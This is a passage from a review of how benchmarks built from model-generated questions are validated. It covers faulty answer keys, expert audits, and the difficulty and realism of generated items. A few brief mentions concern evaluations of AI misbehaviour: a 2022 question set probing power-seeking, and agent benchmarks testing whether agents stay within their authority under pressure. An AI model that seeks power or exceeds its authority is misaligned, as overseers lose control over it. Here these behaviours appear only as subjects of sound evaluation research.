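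Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may have arisen because the generated questions were simpler and more specific than real ones, and because GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o as one of the models compared. This is relevant to Koc, who also uses generated questions to compare language models. The parallel is imperfect because many answers in the RAG study were a sentence or longer, which left more room for differences of style than Koc's one-word answers.

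A builder can also add more rules about the text, as Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did with the BloomQA framework in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*. They started with expert-verified practices recommended in guides to diet, teaching and stroke care. A model then wrote short scenarios in which somebody fails to follow one of the practices, and the question asks which one. The builders gave the model that practice and used it as the keyed answer, so the key doesn't depend on the model's memory. But the key is correct only if the scenario violates that practice and fits none of the other options better.

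Their script rejects a scenario if a field is missing, if the text is too long or too short, or if its hash matches that of an earlier scenario, which catches exact duplicates. It also rejects scenarios containing certain words and phrases, such as "failed to", which might give the answer away, or "never", which tends to make a story unrealistic. No scenario passed for six of the teaching practices.

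None of these rules can determine which practice a scenario violates, so three experts read a random 50 scenarios in each of the three subjects. They found 96% acceptable, and most of the others failed because they subtly hinted at the answer. Their review covered the scenarios, but a model later rewrote the answer options in four versions. The test results raised some doubts about the diet questions, because for five of the 55 diet practices the estimated chance of a correct response was worse than random guessing. This can happen when another option fits the scenario better than the keyed one. When Chen and colleagues removed practices of this kind, no model's estimated accuracy changed by more than 6.2 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same.

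Many builders use a second language model to check content. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *AgentAtlas*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,342 items about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In some items, the model being tested must decide whether the agent should act, ask the user, refuse or stop. In others, it must identify what went wrong in a record of an agent's steps. After a schema check, two models judged whether to keep, revise or discard each item, checking for inconsistent keyed answers, among other things. A further filter removed near-duplicates.

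One of the two judges was the generator itself, which is likely to repeat its own factual errors when judging. No person validated even a sample. Mazaheri and Mazaheri list the single model family and the lack of human validation as limitations, and warn readers not to rank models by the results.

Their data also show how a systematic problem can get past a schema check and two judges. For each record of an agent's steps, the answer key gives the step number of the decisive error. The eight models under test gave that exact number in only 9% to 15% of cases, but came within one step of it in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect a difference in counting, such as whether the first step is step 0 or step 1. Any whole number would look well-formed in that field, and the mismatch was discovered only when other models answered the questions.

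Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, present a benchmark of Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling based on the time of birth. They used a DeepSeek model to extract material from books, write 3,000 multiple-choice questions and verify them. The checks covered the schema and the consistency of the answers. They describe the answer key as "model-generated" and "model-verified", and do not document a comprehensive review by experts.

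They then removed 508 questions, mostly because these were too easy to separate the models. All but one of the 508 had been answered correctly by at least five of the six systems under test. Several models seldom give the same wrong answer, so the keys of the removed questions were probably correct. Any wrong keys therefore became a larger share of what remained. If 150 of the original 3,000 keys (5%) had been wrong and all of them survived, they would make up 6.0% of the remaining 2,492.

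The six systems averaged only 37.0% on questions about a person's career, where guessing would give 25%. As with Koc's Japanese pack, the low score may reflect weak models or doubtful answer keys. Li and Huang warn that the incomplete expert validation limits what anyone can conclude from their results.

Human readers can find problems that these checks miss, but builders do not always use human review to fix or remove faulty items. *When2Call* (2025), a test of whether models know when to use a tool, reports a manual review of about a tenth of the generated data after each change to the prompt. Reviewers judged 94% of 150 answers and 82% of 100 questions to be good. They used the results to improve the prompt, so a similar share of faulty questions may remain among those that nobody read. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) reports faults in 6 of 80 items checked by hand.

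*ClinTraceBench* (2026), a set of 6,271 questions about patients' health records, goes furthest in checking content. The schema check is the lowest of its six levels. At a higher level, a program recalculates each answer from the raw record and compares it with the key. Another check confirms that the question does not contain its answer. The researchers also read 370 questions themselves and agreed with the key on 366. The four disagreements came from two of the nine question types. Recalculating the answers works because they follow from structured records. Koc's script has no such record of who wrote *1984*, so it would need a database or another outside source to check that answer.

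### How common the practice is

Nobody appears to have counted the benchmarks that check only the form of their questions. Bean and colleagues' figure of 31.2% is the share of benchmarks that use generated data, whatever checks followed. The closest evidence comes from van Elburg and colleagues, who cite six earlier projects that tested RAG systems on generated questions. According to them, earlier benchmarks of this kind either assumed that the generated questions were valid, without comparing them with human labels, or needed additional labelled data. This shows a habit of trusting generated questions, but some of the projects filtered their items, so they can't all be treated as examples of schema-only validation.

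Published papers are a poor basis for such a count because builders usually describe the checks they ran and seldom list the ones they skipped. If a paper mentions only a schema check, people may still have read the questions carefully. Koc is unusual in stating what the script does not check. Of the projects described here, only Koc's both reports a check of form alone and draws conclusions about models from the scores. Any count would also miss private tests, because outsiders cannot see their questions or the checks run on them.

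## Factual and logical errors that pass a schema check

An item can fit its schema and still be faulty. The table lists eight common faults, each with an example that an ordinary schema check would accept.

| Fault | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | "Which is the longest river in France?" Keyed answer: "Seine" | The Loire is longer |
| No correct option | "What is 15% of 80?" Options: 8, 10, 15, 18. Keyed answer: "10" | The answer is 12 |
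| Several correct options | "Which of these numbers is prime?" Options: 4, 7, 9, 11. Keyed answer: "7" | 11 is also prime |
| False premise | "In which year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity?" Keyed answer: "1921" | Einstein won the 1921 prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect |
| Missing context | "Why did the company in the passage close its factory?" Keyed answer: "Falling sales" | The item contains no passage |
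| Answer revealed | "In which palace did diplomats sign the Treaty of Versailles?" Keyed answer: "Palace of Versailles" | The question contains the answer |
| Outdated answer | "How many member states does the European Union have?" Keyed answer: "28" | The United Kingdom left in 2020, so there are 27 |
| False supporting text | "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" Keyed answer: "Mary Shelley". Context: "Mary Shelley, the wife of Lord Byron, wrote *Frankenstein*." | Her husband was Percy Shelley |

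These faults can overlap. The Einstein question, for example, has a false premise and therefore no strictly correct answer. Other researchers classify the faults slightly differently. *From Small to Large* (2026), which checks the answer keys of existing medical questions, distinguishes between keys that are wrong, keys that are outdated, and keys that are right but have an equally defensible alternative. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds grading issues, such as a scoring program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". The table leaves out that fault because it lies in the scoring rule.

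### Wrong and outdated keys

A generator working from memory writes the text that its training made likely, and a famous wrong answer can be more likely than an obscure right one. For example, a model that has not reliably learned the lengths of French rivers may name the Seine as the longest instead of the Loire, because the Seine runs through Paris and probably appears in far more texts. The error will read as fluently as a correct answer.

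Sometimes a model states the relevant fact and still marks the wrong option. In *Not Ready for Prime Time*, Lipow and Rowe (2025) had four small open models write questions for an introductory course on AI. One question described a family of statistical methods and asked which of four options was not an example of it. The model marked conditional random fields as the answer, although they belong to the family. The right answer was support vector machines, and the model had noted beside that option that it was not a method of this kind. Lipow and Rowe found that questions containing a "not" often went wrong like this.

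A single misunderstanding can also make many answer keys wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* describes a group of mathematics questions with answer keys calculated as if percentage growth added the same amount each year. A generator that makes this mistake once is likely to repeat it whenever the topic comes up, so a builder who finds one such error should check every similar item.

Answer keys can be outdated because a model's training data ends on some date, and most of the text is older still. One of Lipow and Rowe's models asked which of four tasks was not a common application of AI and gave "creating art" as the answer, which would have been reasonable a few years earlier. Supplying reference material didn't prevent such errors. Even a perfect check at the time of writing would miss an answer that goes out of date later, but adding a date to the question ("How many member states did the European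 Union have in 2015?") keeps the answer correct.

### Options that are all wrong, or right more than once

The statements in a multiple-choice item have to be consistent with one another. If the model writes the options before it has worked out the answer, the correct answer may not be among them. The schema still requires a letter in the answer field, so the model picks one. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) gives an example from a data science course in which none of the options was correct. The model had the course materials but reasoned about them incorrectly.

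A question can have a second correct answer because a good distractor is close to the truth, and the closer a generator tries to make it, the greater the risk that it is true. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied this in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra options. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the keyed answer is "zero". The added distractor "does not change" means the same thing. Models lose marks on this question only because they have to choose between two wordings of the right answer.

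Adding options multiplies the risk. If each distractor has a small chance q of being accidentally correct, and the distractors are independent, then

P(at least one second correct answer) = 1 − (1 − q)^k,

where k is the number of distractors. With q = 2%, an item with three distractors has a 5.9% chance of this fault, and an item with nine has a 16.6% chance. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options where MMLU has four.

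Balepur and colleagues used language models to judge the items in MMLU and MMLU-Pro. They found that the share of items with distractors that were actually correct rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%. These percentages are uncertain because the models' judgments agreed only moderately with those of human annotators. The increases are more reliable than the percentages themselves, since the same models judged both benchmarks and presumably had similar false-positive rates on each.

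*Can Large Language Models Generate Reliable Test Items?*, a study presented at an education conference in April 2026, points to the same conclusion. It compares model-written with human-written items for RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. The model-written keys contained less hallucination (made-up or unsupported content) than the human-written ones, but the model-written distractors contained more. The result for distractors is harder to interpret because a distractor is supposed to be false. A made-up one may work as intended unless it is so far from the passage that nobody would choose it.

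Models do not reliably repair faulty questions when asked. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a Claude Sonnet model and a large Qwen model questions from TruthfulQA, a human-written benchmark about common misconceptions, along with a list of the writing errors in each. The errors came from a 19-rule rubric used in education, which covers unclear wording and giveaways as well as faulty options. The repairs reduced the share of questions that broke at least two rules from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but introduced a new error into 56% to 68% of the questions. Models judged the errors here too, so some may not be real, but the repaired set was clearly still far from error-free.

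### Questions that presuppose too much or give the answer away

False premises probably arise when a model joins facts that often appear together. Einstein, relativity and the Nobel Prize are often mentioned on the same pages, so a question that links all three reads naturally. The error is easy to overlook because the keyed answer may be correct for a slightly different question, as it is here.

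Elaborate questions have more room for such faults. In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet add steps to existing mathematics problems. In one original problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, for a total of 3 bolts. The extended version makes the design 5 times larger, then 9 times "more intricate", then 6 times "more elaborate", and asks how many more bolts the robe needs than "the original estimate of 18 bolts". The problem gives no basis for that estimate and no reason why a design nine times as intricate should take nine times the fabric.

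The keyed answer to the robe problem is 1,764. When the researchers gave Claude the finished question without the worked solution, it multiplied the 18 bolts and answered 5,814. Xu and colleagues present the problem as evidence that their method can produce questions too hard for the model that wrote them. A program calculated the key, so the arithmetic is sound, but a reader could fairly object that the question is unclear.

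Questions can lack necessary context because the generator often has a passage, a tool description or a set of course notes in its prompt that the person or model answering does not see. For example, "Why did the company close its factory?" is clear only to someone who has the passage. A doctor reviewing questions on laboratory medicine noticed a related error, in which the keyed answer assumed a diagnosis that the question never gave.

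Giveaways occur when the model makes the opposite mistake and puts too much of the answer into the item. Of Lipow and Rowe's fill-in-the-blank questions, 15% contained their own answer. One asked for the name of the concept of "representing knowledge in a form that computers can understand", and the answer was "knowledge representation". In multiple-choice questions, the models tended to qualify the correct answer carefully and leave the distractors short. Correct answers were on average 1.45 times as long as wrong ones, or 1.2 times when the models had source material. The words "always" and "never" appeared mainly in wrong options. The answer to 78% of the true/false questions was "true".

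Giveaways are hard to detect. A common test gives a model the options without the question and counts how often it still finds the answer. Balepur and colleagues show that this can greatly overstate the problem. On TruthfulQA, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but usually by working out what the question must be, which takes real knowledge. Only 6% remained after the researchers excluded those cases. *SciCustom* (2026) tested 500 generated science questions by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the options and a simplified question without the scientific context. The model answered only 22% correctly, which is close to guessing. This is good evidence against obvious giveaways, but it doesn't show that the answer keys are right, because wrong keys would also produce a low score.

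False supporting text often does not affect scores, because exact-match scoring does not use the context. A generator that has to fill a context field will often add a detail that makes the sentence sound informative, and each added detail could be wrong.

### What reviewers found in model-written items

People with subject knowledge have reviewed samples of model-written questions in several fields. Their results are the best guide to how often these errors occur, although the studies count different things.

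The most direct comparison with human writers is *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for a Hong Kong examination in emergency medicine, and 26 specialists wrote another 100 from the same guidelines. Six other specialists reviewed both sets and found factual errors in 6 of the model's questions and 4 of the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But 11 of the model's questions had several correct answers or none, compared with 1 of the human questions, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

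Six of the model's questions contained a logical cue to the answer and six repeated a word from it, while none of the specialists' questions did either. However, 15 of the specialists' questions had unclear wording, against 3 of the model's, and 24 had errors of grammar or spelling, against none. A reviewer who reads quickly could therefore miss the flaws in the model's questions, which were more clearly written but had more problems in their answer options. The reviewers knew which questions came from the model, and this may have influenced their judgement.

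*Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* (Ould Ismail, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of 260 questions, which GPT-4 wrote for doctors training in laboratory medicine during the 2024–25 academic year. Nineteen pathology educators reviewed the questions, though usually only one read each question. They kept 108 unchanged, edited 86 and discarded 66.

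Most of the 66 discarded questions were too easy, too obscure or off the point, so the 25% discard rate is not an error rate. Fourteen were discarded for technical faults, including 7 in which the correct answer was missing from the options. Those 14 make up 5% of all 260 questions, but this underestimates the share of faulty items because some of the edited questions had also been wrong. One reviewer called an answer "totally incorrect as initially written", and another changed the options so that a different choice became the best one.

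Outside medicine, Xu and colleagues sampled 30 problems from each of their two mathematics sets, and two annotators judged nearly 90% to be valid. The rest were ambiguous, incomplete, open to several answers or inconsistent with the answer key. The sampled problems had already passed checks by a program and two language models, including GPT-4o, all of which missed the faults in about 10% of them.

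*When2Call* reports that 94% of answers and 82% of questions are good, but its own checklist records 3 faulty answers in 150 and 9 faulty questions in 100, which would make the figures 98% and 91%. The lower percentages seem to come from dividing the number of faults by 50, the number of samples of each type, instead of by the total. Elsewhere the paper gives 92% for questions. The generator was Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024.

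All nine faulty questions in *When2Call* were meant to be unanswerable with the available tool. Four lacked context because they used "the" to refer to something they had not mentioned before. Three could be partly answered without any tool, and two were too vague.

| Study | Generator | Items | Who judged | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 | 100 | Six emergency-medicine specialists | 6 with factual errors; 11 with several correct answers or none |
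| Ould Ismail and colleagues | GPT-4, 2024–25 | 260 | 19 pathology educators | 14 discarded for technical faults; others corrected |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025, after filtering | 30 from each of two sets | Two annotators with computing backgrounds | About 10% |
| *When2Call* | Mixtral 8x22B, 2025 | 150 answers and 100 questions | The researchers | 3 answers and 9 questions |
| Lipow and Rowe | Four small open models, 2025 | 300 multiple-choice and 150 true/false | The researchers | 8% and 24% unusable |

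The figures are also imprecise because the samples are small. Six errors in 100 questions are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 12%.

### Older generators

Earlier models did much worse. Law and colleagues cite error rates of 30% to 40% in studies of ChatGPT-3.5, though they add that those studies often used poorer prompts. Lipow and Rowe cite a study in which GPT-4 supplied the correct answer to 79% of its own programming questions.

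In *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026) combined 15 health education studies published by November 2024. Ten used ChatGPT-3.5 and four used ChatGPT-4. They concluded that ChatGPT-4's questions may be about as good as human ones in relevance, clarity and quality of distractors, but rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Only five studies included human-written questions for comparison, and the review has no pooled comparison with humans on whether the answers were correct, so it offers little help in estimating how many answer keys are wrong.

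Older sets also contain faults that a modern generator would rarely produce. In 2022 Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions meant to reveal traits such as a desire for power. People wrote roughly a third of them and language models wrote the rest. Some model-written options end with a hint, such as "(PICK THIS)". Other entries have options but no question, or several questions run together. In a few categories, including power-seeking, the whole answer key is reversed, so a model that does not seek power would be scored as power-seeking. The human-written questions also have faults, including inconsistent numbers of options.

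A schema check could catch the missing questions, but not the hints or the reversed keys. When a key is reversed, one labelling mistake affects every item in a category, which harms the results far more than the same number of errors scattered at random.

### Why no single error rate applies

The studies show why it would be unsafe to apply a figure from the table, such as 6% or 10%, to unchecked sets in general.

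Question quality varies greatly by subject, even with the same generator and prompt. In the pathology study, reviewers discarded 42% of the microbiology questions but kept 60% of the molecular pathology questions unchanged. Some of the difference may come from the reviewers, since each subspecialty had its own, but microbiology also depends on guidelines and laboratory practice that change over time.

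Harder questions probably contain more errors, because the generator has more steps to get right. A set of sums like "5 + 7" may contain no wrong answer keys. GPT-4o rejected about 42% of the problems that Xu and colleagues had derived from competition mathematics, compared with 21% of those derived from primary-school arithmetic. This is only rough evidence, since GPT-4o also rejected problems whose arithmetic was correct but whose story was unrealistic, such as those in which someone had to eat an enormous amount of food.

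A question's form can matter as much as its content. Lipow and Rowe judged 24% of true/false questions unusable but none of the fill-in-the-blank questions, although the same model wrote both. The fill-in-the-blank questions had other weaknesses, such as vagueness and the giveaways described above, but Lipow and Rowe did not consider these enough to make a question unusable. A stricter reviewer might have counted them and reported a much higher rate.

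Generators may also make more errors in languages they handle less well, but the audits in the table cover only English questions, so they don't provide an error rate for a set like Koc's Japanese pack. Most of the audits also cover models that are small or date from 2024 or earlier. A leading model of late 2026 should make fewer plain factual errors on easy topics, but the repair experiment suggests that even fairly recent models have trouble keeping a set of options free of faults.

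*Can AI Write MCQs?* (2026), a study of nursing questions, notes that results across the literature are inconsistent and hard to compare because researchers use different models, prompts, subjects and ways of judging. Published documentation may not make comparison easier, since 23% of the 39 multiple-choice datasets that Balepur and colleagues surveyed reported no quality control.

A benchmark builder can estimate the proportion of wrong answer keys in a set by having a competent person check a random sample. If the true proportion is e, the chance of finding no wrong keys in n items is about (1 − e)^n. With n = 50, that chance is below 5% when e exceeds about 5.8%, so finding no wrong keys makes a rate above about 6% unlikely, provided that the reader can recognise a wrong key. The result cannot show that the rate is zero, and it applies only to items from the same generator, prompt and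 subject.

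## Plausibility and difficulty compared with human-written items

Good writing makes faulty items harder to notice when a person checks a sample of generated questions. When people write questions, careless wording often goes with careless thinking, so readers treat poor wording as a sign of error. This doesn't work with a language model, which writes false items as smoothly as true ones. In the study by Law and colleagues, GPT-4o's medical questions combined clear wording with faulty options.

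The prompt strengthens the impression, because builders usually put their rules for a good item into it and reviewers then judge the items by the same rules. An item can satisfy every rule and still have a wrong answer key, or be of little use because every model under test gets it right. A reader can't easily see either fault in the item itself. Two research teams therefore had people judge generated and human-written items and then gave both kinds to test-takers, who were language models in one study and schoolchildren in the other.

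### New questions for two reading benchmarks

Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model in early 2024, write new questions for passages from two established benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP. People had written the original questions in both, using passages from Wikipedia. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing or adding figures from different parts of a passage.

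One of the researchers judged whether each question was valid, meaning it followed the original guidelines for question writers. A CondaQA question that only asks for a fact stated in the passage is invalid, even if its answer is accurate.

The instructions that human writers had followed worked badly as prompts. The first prompts the team wrote from scratch were not much better, with 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions valid. Using further model calls to filter the questions raised these figures to 72.8% for CondaQA and 88.7% for DROP. The crucial filter for CondaQA rejected questions that repeated the negation. Showing the model nine types of reasoning question helped for DROP, but a similar list for CondaQA made the results much worse.

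The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16 in a small trial, but 88.7% were valid in the later sample of about 100. A prompt with a true validity rate of 88.7% would produce 16 valid questions in a row about 15% of the time (0.887^16), and trying many prompts and keeping the best makes such a lucky result more likely.

Sixteen researchers and doctoral students in language processing then compared generated questions with human-written ones, shown in random order, and judged which better fitted the guidelines. The reported percentages imply that they narrowly favored the generated questions, preferring them in 11 CondaQA comparisons out of 31 and the human-written ones in 10, with 8 against 6 out of 32 for DROP. The rest were ties. The lead was clearer among generated questions that both the annotator and the researcher had judged valid, at 8 to 3 for CondaQA and 7 to 1 for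 DROP.

The annotators also compared edits, which are small changes to a passage or question that test whether a model is following the text. They preferred the generated version more often for all three types of CondaQA edit, though only narrowly for two of them, and the human-written version more often for DROP. Gill and colleagues think the generated material did well because it was simpler and kept closely to the definitions. Human writers had interpreted the guidelines more freely and added some flair, which seemed like a fault when compared with a stricter version.

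The same data suggest that a single reader's verdict is unreliable. Of the 31 generated CondaQA questions, the researcher judged 24 valid and the annotators judged 20 valid, but only 15 were judged valid by both. Random approval at those rates would produce an overlap of about 15.5 (24 × 20 / 31). For DROP, the overlap was 22 and the chance figure is 21.9. The paper does not report these chance figures, and the samples are small, but the two sets of verdicts seem to have had almost nothing in common beyond a general tendency to approve.

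### Easier questions and a different ranking

To compare difficulty, the team kept only generated questions that the researcher had judged valid. Three paid annotators answered each one, and a question stayed in the test only if at least two agreed. Their shared answer became the key, so the keys came from people instead of GPT-4-Turbo. Any loss of difficulty is therefore separate from factual error and could also occur in a generated benchmark whose keys were all correct.

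Five models answered both versions. The CondaQA scores below are percentages of correct answers. The DROP scores use token F1, which gives partial credit when a response shares some words with the answer key.

| Model | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human-written | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
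| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions. The average gain was 6.8 points on CondaQA and 20.8 on DROP.

Much of the DROP gap arose because the human-written sample was unusually hard. Gill and colleagues needed questions that other researchers had already edited in a particular way. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on these questions but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated set. For that model, at least, the generated questions were about as hard as ordinary DROP questions.

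CondaQA gives the fairer comparison, because the two models that the team ran on both the sample and the full benchmark scored about the same on both. But requiring two annotators to agree may have removed some of the harder generated questions along with the ambiguous ones.

The generated material was generally easier for models, but not in every result. A stricter measure, consistency, gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for the original passage and every edited version of it. On CondaQA, three models had higher consistency on the generated material, but Qwen's was slightly lower and Llama's fell from 51.2 to 36.4.

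The ranking on CondaQA also changed. GPT-4o came last on the human-written questions and first on the generated ones, and only four of the ten pairs of models kept their order. Some models gained much more than others on the generated questions, whereas a uniform drop in difficulty would have left the ranking unchanged. The generated set had only 59 questions, so each was worth 1.7 points and chance could explain some of the change in order. The order on DROP stayed the same.

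The reason the questions were easier is less certain. In CondaQA they were much shorter, averaging 18 words against 27 for the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues also wonder whether their prompts, which split the task into small steps and checked each one, made the questions more valid but less difficult. GPT-4-Turbo's familiarity with its own writing doesn't seem to be the main reason, since it gained less on CondaQA than GPT-4o and o3-mini did.

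The loss matters little for a smoke test like Koc's, but much more for a benchmark meant to separate strong models. Gill and colleagues recommend generated items for cheap, large-scale tests like Koc's. Their generator is old, and a newer one may write harder questions, but a benchmark builder would have to measure the difficulty with test-takers.

### Generated items in a school test

*Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* (Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues, 2025) compares generated items with those of TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. IEA, which runs TIMSS, published the report. GPT-4o wrote items in Polish for fourth-grade pupils, with up to five real TIMSS items in the prompt as examples.

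For each subject, five experienced teachers first rated 80 generated items and 20 originals. The researchers had removed nine obviously unusable items, mostly duplicates. The table's range for generated items covers four versions of the prompt.

| Teachers' ratings | Maths, TIMSS | Maths, generated | Science, TIMSS | Science, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content is correct | 94% | 85–95% | 92% | 82–90% |
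| Exactly one correct option | 93% | 88–92% | 80% | 83–91% |
| Difficulty suits the pupils | 91% | 72–84% | 82% | 62–68% |
| Ready to use | 66% | 46–63% | 58% | 39–51% |
| Attractiveness, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.6–3.9 | 3.8 | 3.0–3.2 |

The generated items scored close to the originals on correctness, and the differences could be due to chance. They did worse on difficulty and attractiveness. The teachers agreed well with one another about correctness but poorly about attractiveness and readiness for use, so the ratings for those two are less reliable. The science ratings have a further weakness because the prompt mistakenly described the skills to be tested in terms of mathematics. The team corrected this before the next stage.

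Teachers found weaknesses even in correct items. One item asked for 15 + 27 and offered 32, 42, 52 and 62. A teacher would have replaced 52 and 62 with 41 and 43, which are closer to the mistakes children make. Other items had more obvious faults. One stated that 84 is a multiple of 4 and asked for the largest number pupils could add to it and still get a multiple of 4, but there is no largest number. Another described a dog that always ate the fruit that fell from a tree, until one day it left some, and asked for two reasons why.

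For the field test, the researchers gave 96 generated items and 96 originals to 1,201 pupils in southern Poland in autumn 2024. Each pupil answered a quarter of the items, so about 300 pupils saw each one. The researchers had excluded generated items that were near-duplicates, contained false statements or were multiple-choice with no correct option. They corrected only small wording errors in the items they used. A third of the set consisted of items that the teachers had rated well.

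They analysed the answers with a standard model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, with 0 as the average, and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. If a = 1, an average pupil has an 88% chance of answering correctly when b = −2 and a 12% chance when b = 2. The team flagged items with b below −2 as too easy and those with b above 2 as too hard. They also flagged items with a below 0.5. A negative a means that stronger pupils do worse on the item than weaker ones.

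| Problem | Maths, TIMSS (47 items) | Maths, generated (48) | Science, TIMSS (48) | Science, generated (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Too hard | 1 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Low but positive discrimination | 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Negative discrimination | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A distractor that hardly anyone chose | 14 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Any problem, including some not listed | 18 | 23 | 19 | 32 |

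Difficulty accounts for most of the difference. It was out of range for 32 of the 96 generated items but only 5 of the 95 originals. The generated multiple-choice maths items tended to be too easy, and more than half of the generated open-ended science items were too hard. The originals' apparent weakness in distractors is partly an effect of the rules, because the team didn't check distractors on items that at least 85% of pupils answered correctly, which exempted many of the generated maths items.

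The generated items measured largely the same ability as the originals. The abilities measured by the two sets had an estimated correlation of 0.88 in maths and 0.90 in science. But some generated items repeated one another. Two required pupils to find the area of a rectangle measuring 8 by 5 centimetres, so a pupil who could do one got credit twice.

Expert selection helped with science but not with maths. Of the 16 science items chosen for good ratings, 3 were too easy or too hard, compared with 8 and 7 in the two groups of 16 not chosen this way. For maths, the figures were 6, 3 and 5. Three of the four items with negative discrimination were also among those chosen for good ratings. These numbers are small, but they show that experienced teachers can rate an item highly even when weaker pupils do better on it than stronger ones.

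The field test puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because it compares the model's lightly filtered output with TIMSS items, which go through long drafting and piloting before use. It therefore doesn't show that people write better first drafts. The field test's comparison is still the relevant one for schema-only validation, because the builder puts the model's first draft into the benchmark.

### Difficulty labels

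One prompt in the field test asked for challenging questions. It produced some harder items, but also more very easy ones. If builders request "easy" or "hard" items and store that word as a label, as Koc's script does, the label may not match the item's actual difficulty.

A model may also misjudge the difficulty of questions that already exist. In *QuantumBench* (2025), a test of quantum science, experts rated most questions at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale. A GPT-5 model spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, which may mean it could not distinguish between them.

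A difficulty label that is accurate for people may be wrong for models. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often said "torch". *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compares models with five French speakers on French trivia. The speakers' scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to guessing at every level on topics they didn't know.

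The Polish results can't be applied directly to a benchmark for language models, since an item too hard for a ten-year-old may be trivial for a model. The safer way to label difficulty is to run several models of known strength and count how many get each item right. Items that all of them miss need checking, in case the answer key is wrong.

### Scenarios with no fact to look up

Some benchmarks describe an invented situation and test what a model does in it. There may be no document or database to check such an item against, but the situation should be one that could occur, because developers want to predict how the model will behave in real situations. Plausibility is therefore one of the main requirements for these items, even though it is only weak evidence that a factual item is correct.

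The most detailed ratings of generated scenarios come from a study of online shopping. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini the names of 300 types of household product and asked it to list as many uses for each as possible. It produced 2,925 short scenarios, such as using a lap blanket against office air conditioning. Three people reviewed each scenario, and 89 scenarios (3.0%) seemed unlikely to at least two of the three.

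Only 8 of the 89 were unrealistic in the ordinary sense, such as a hair-removal party at home. Most had other faults. In 35 cases the product was wrong for the job, as with a kitchen floor mat for draining food. Another 21 described something like choosing or buying the product instead of using it. Seven faults came from a single product, a kitchen-paper holder, because the model wrote about the paper instead of the holder.

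Implausible scenarios were more common towards the end of each list. When Hagiri and colleagues kept only the first five scenarios per product, the number of implausible ones fell from 89 to 28. This also removed about half of all scenarios, so the rate fell less sharply, from 3.0% to about 1.9%. Among the removed scenarios, the rate was about 4.3%. The model probably produced the obvious ideas first and more far-fetched ones later. Builders can ask for shorter lists, but they may lose variety because the first ideas are also the most predictable.

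The 3.0% figure depends heavily on who was rating. Individual raters marked between 2.4% and 21.5% of their scenarios as implausible, so a different panel could have reported a rate several times higher for the same text. The form also favoured approval, because a scenario counted as plausible unless somebody marked it.

Benchmarks of AI agents use longer scenarios, and programs can check only parts of them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to confirm that an agent can complete each task, but a solvable task may still describe a situation that nobody would meet. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authority under pressure, added a human review. In one of its scenarios, an agent handles a building permit whose summary lists every inspection as passed, although a fire inspection is still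 pending in the records.

People wrote 112 of the scenarios, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 960, which had to pass a filter that included scoring by a second model. Two students with a background in AI then each reviewed the same 160 of the 960. They rated how realistic each scenario was, whether it fitted its risk category and how well its tools suited the task. Realism averaged 4.31 out of 5. Jia and colleagues counted a judgement as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3, and 307 of the 320 judgements passed (95.9%). The students reached the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

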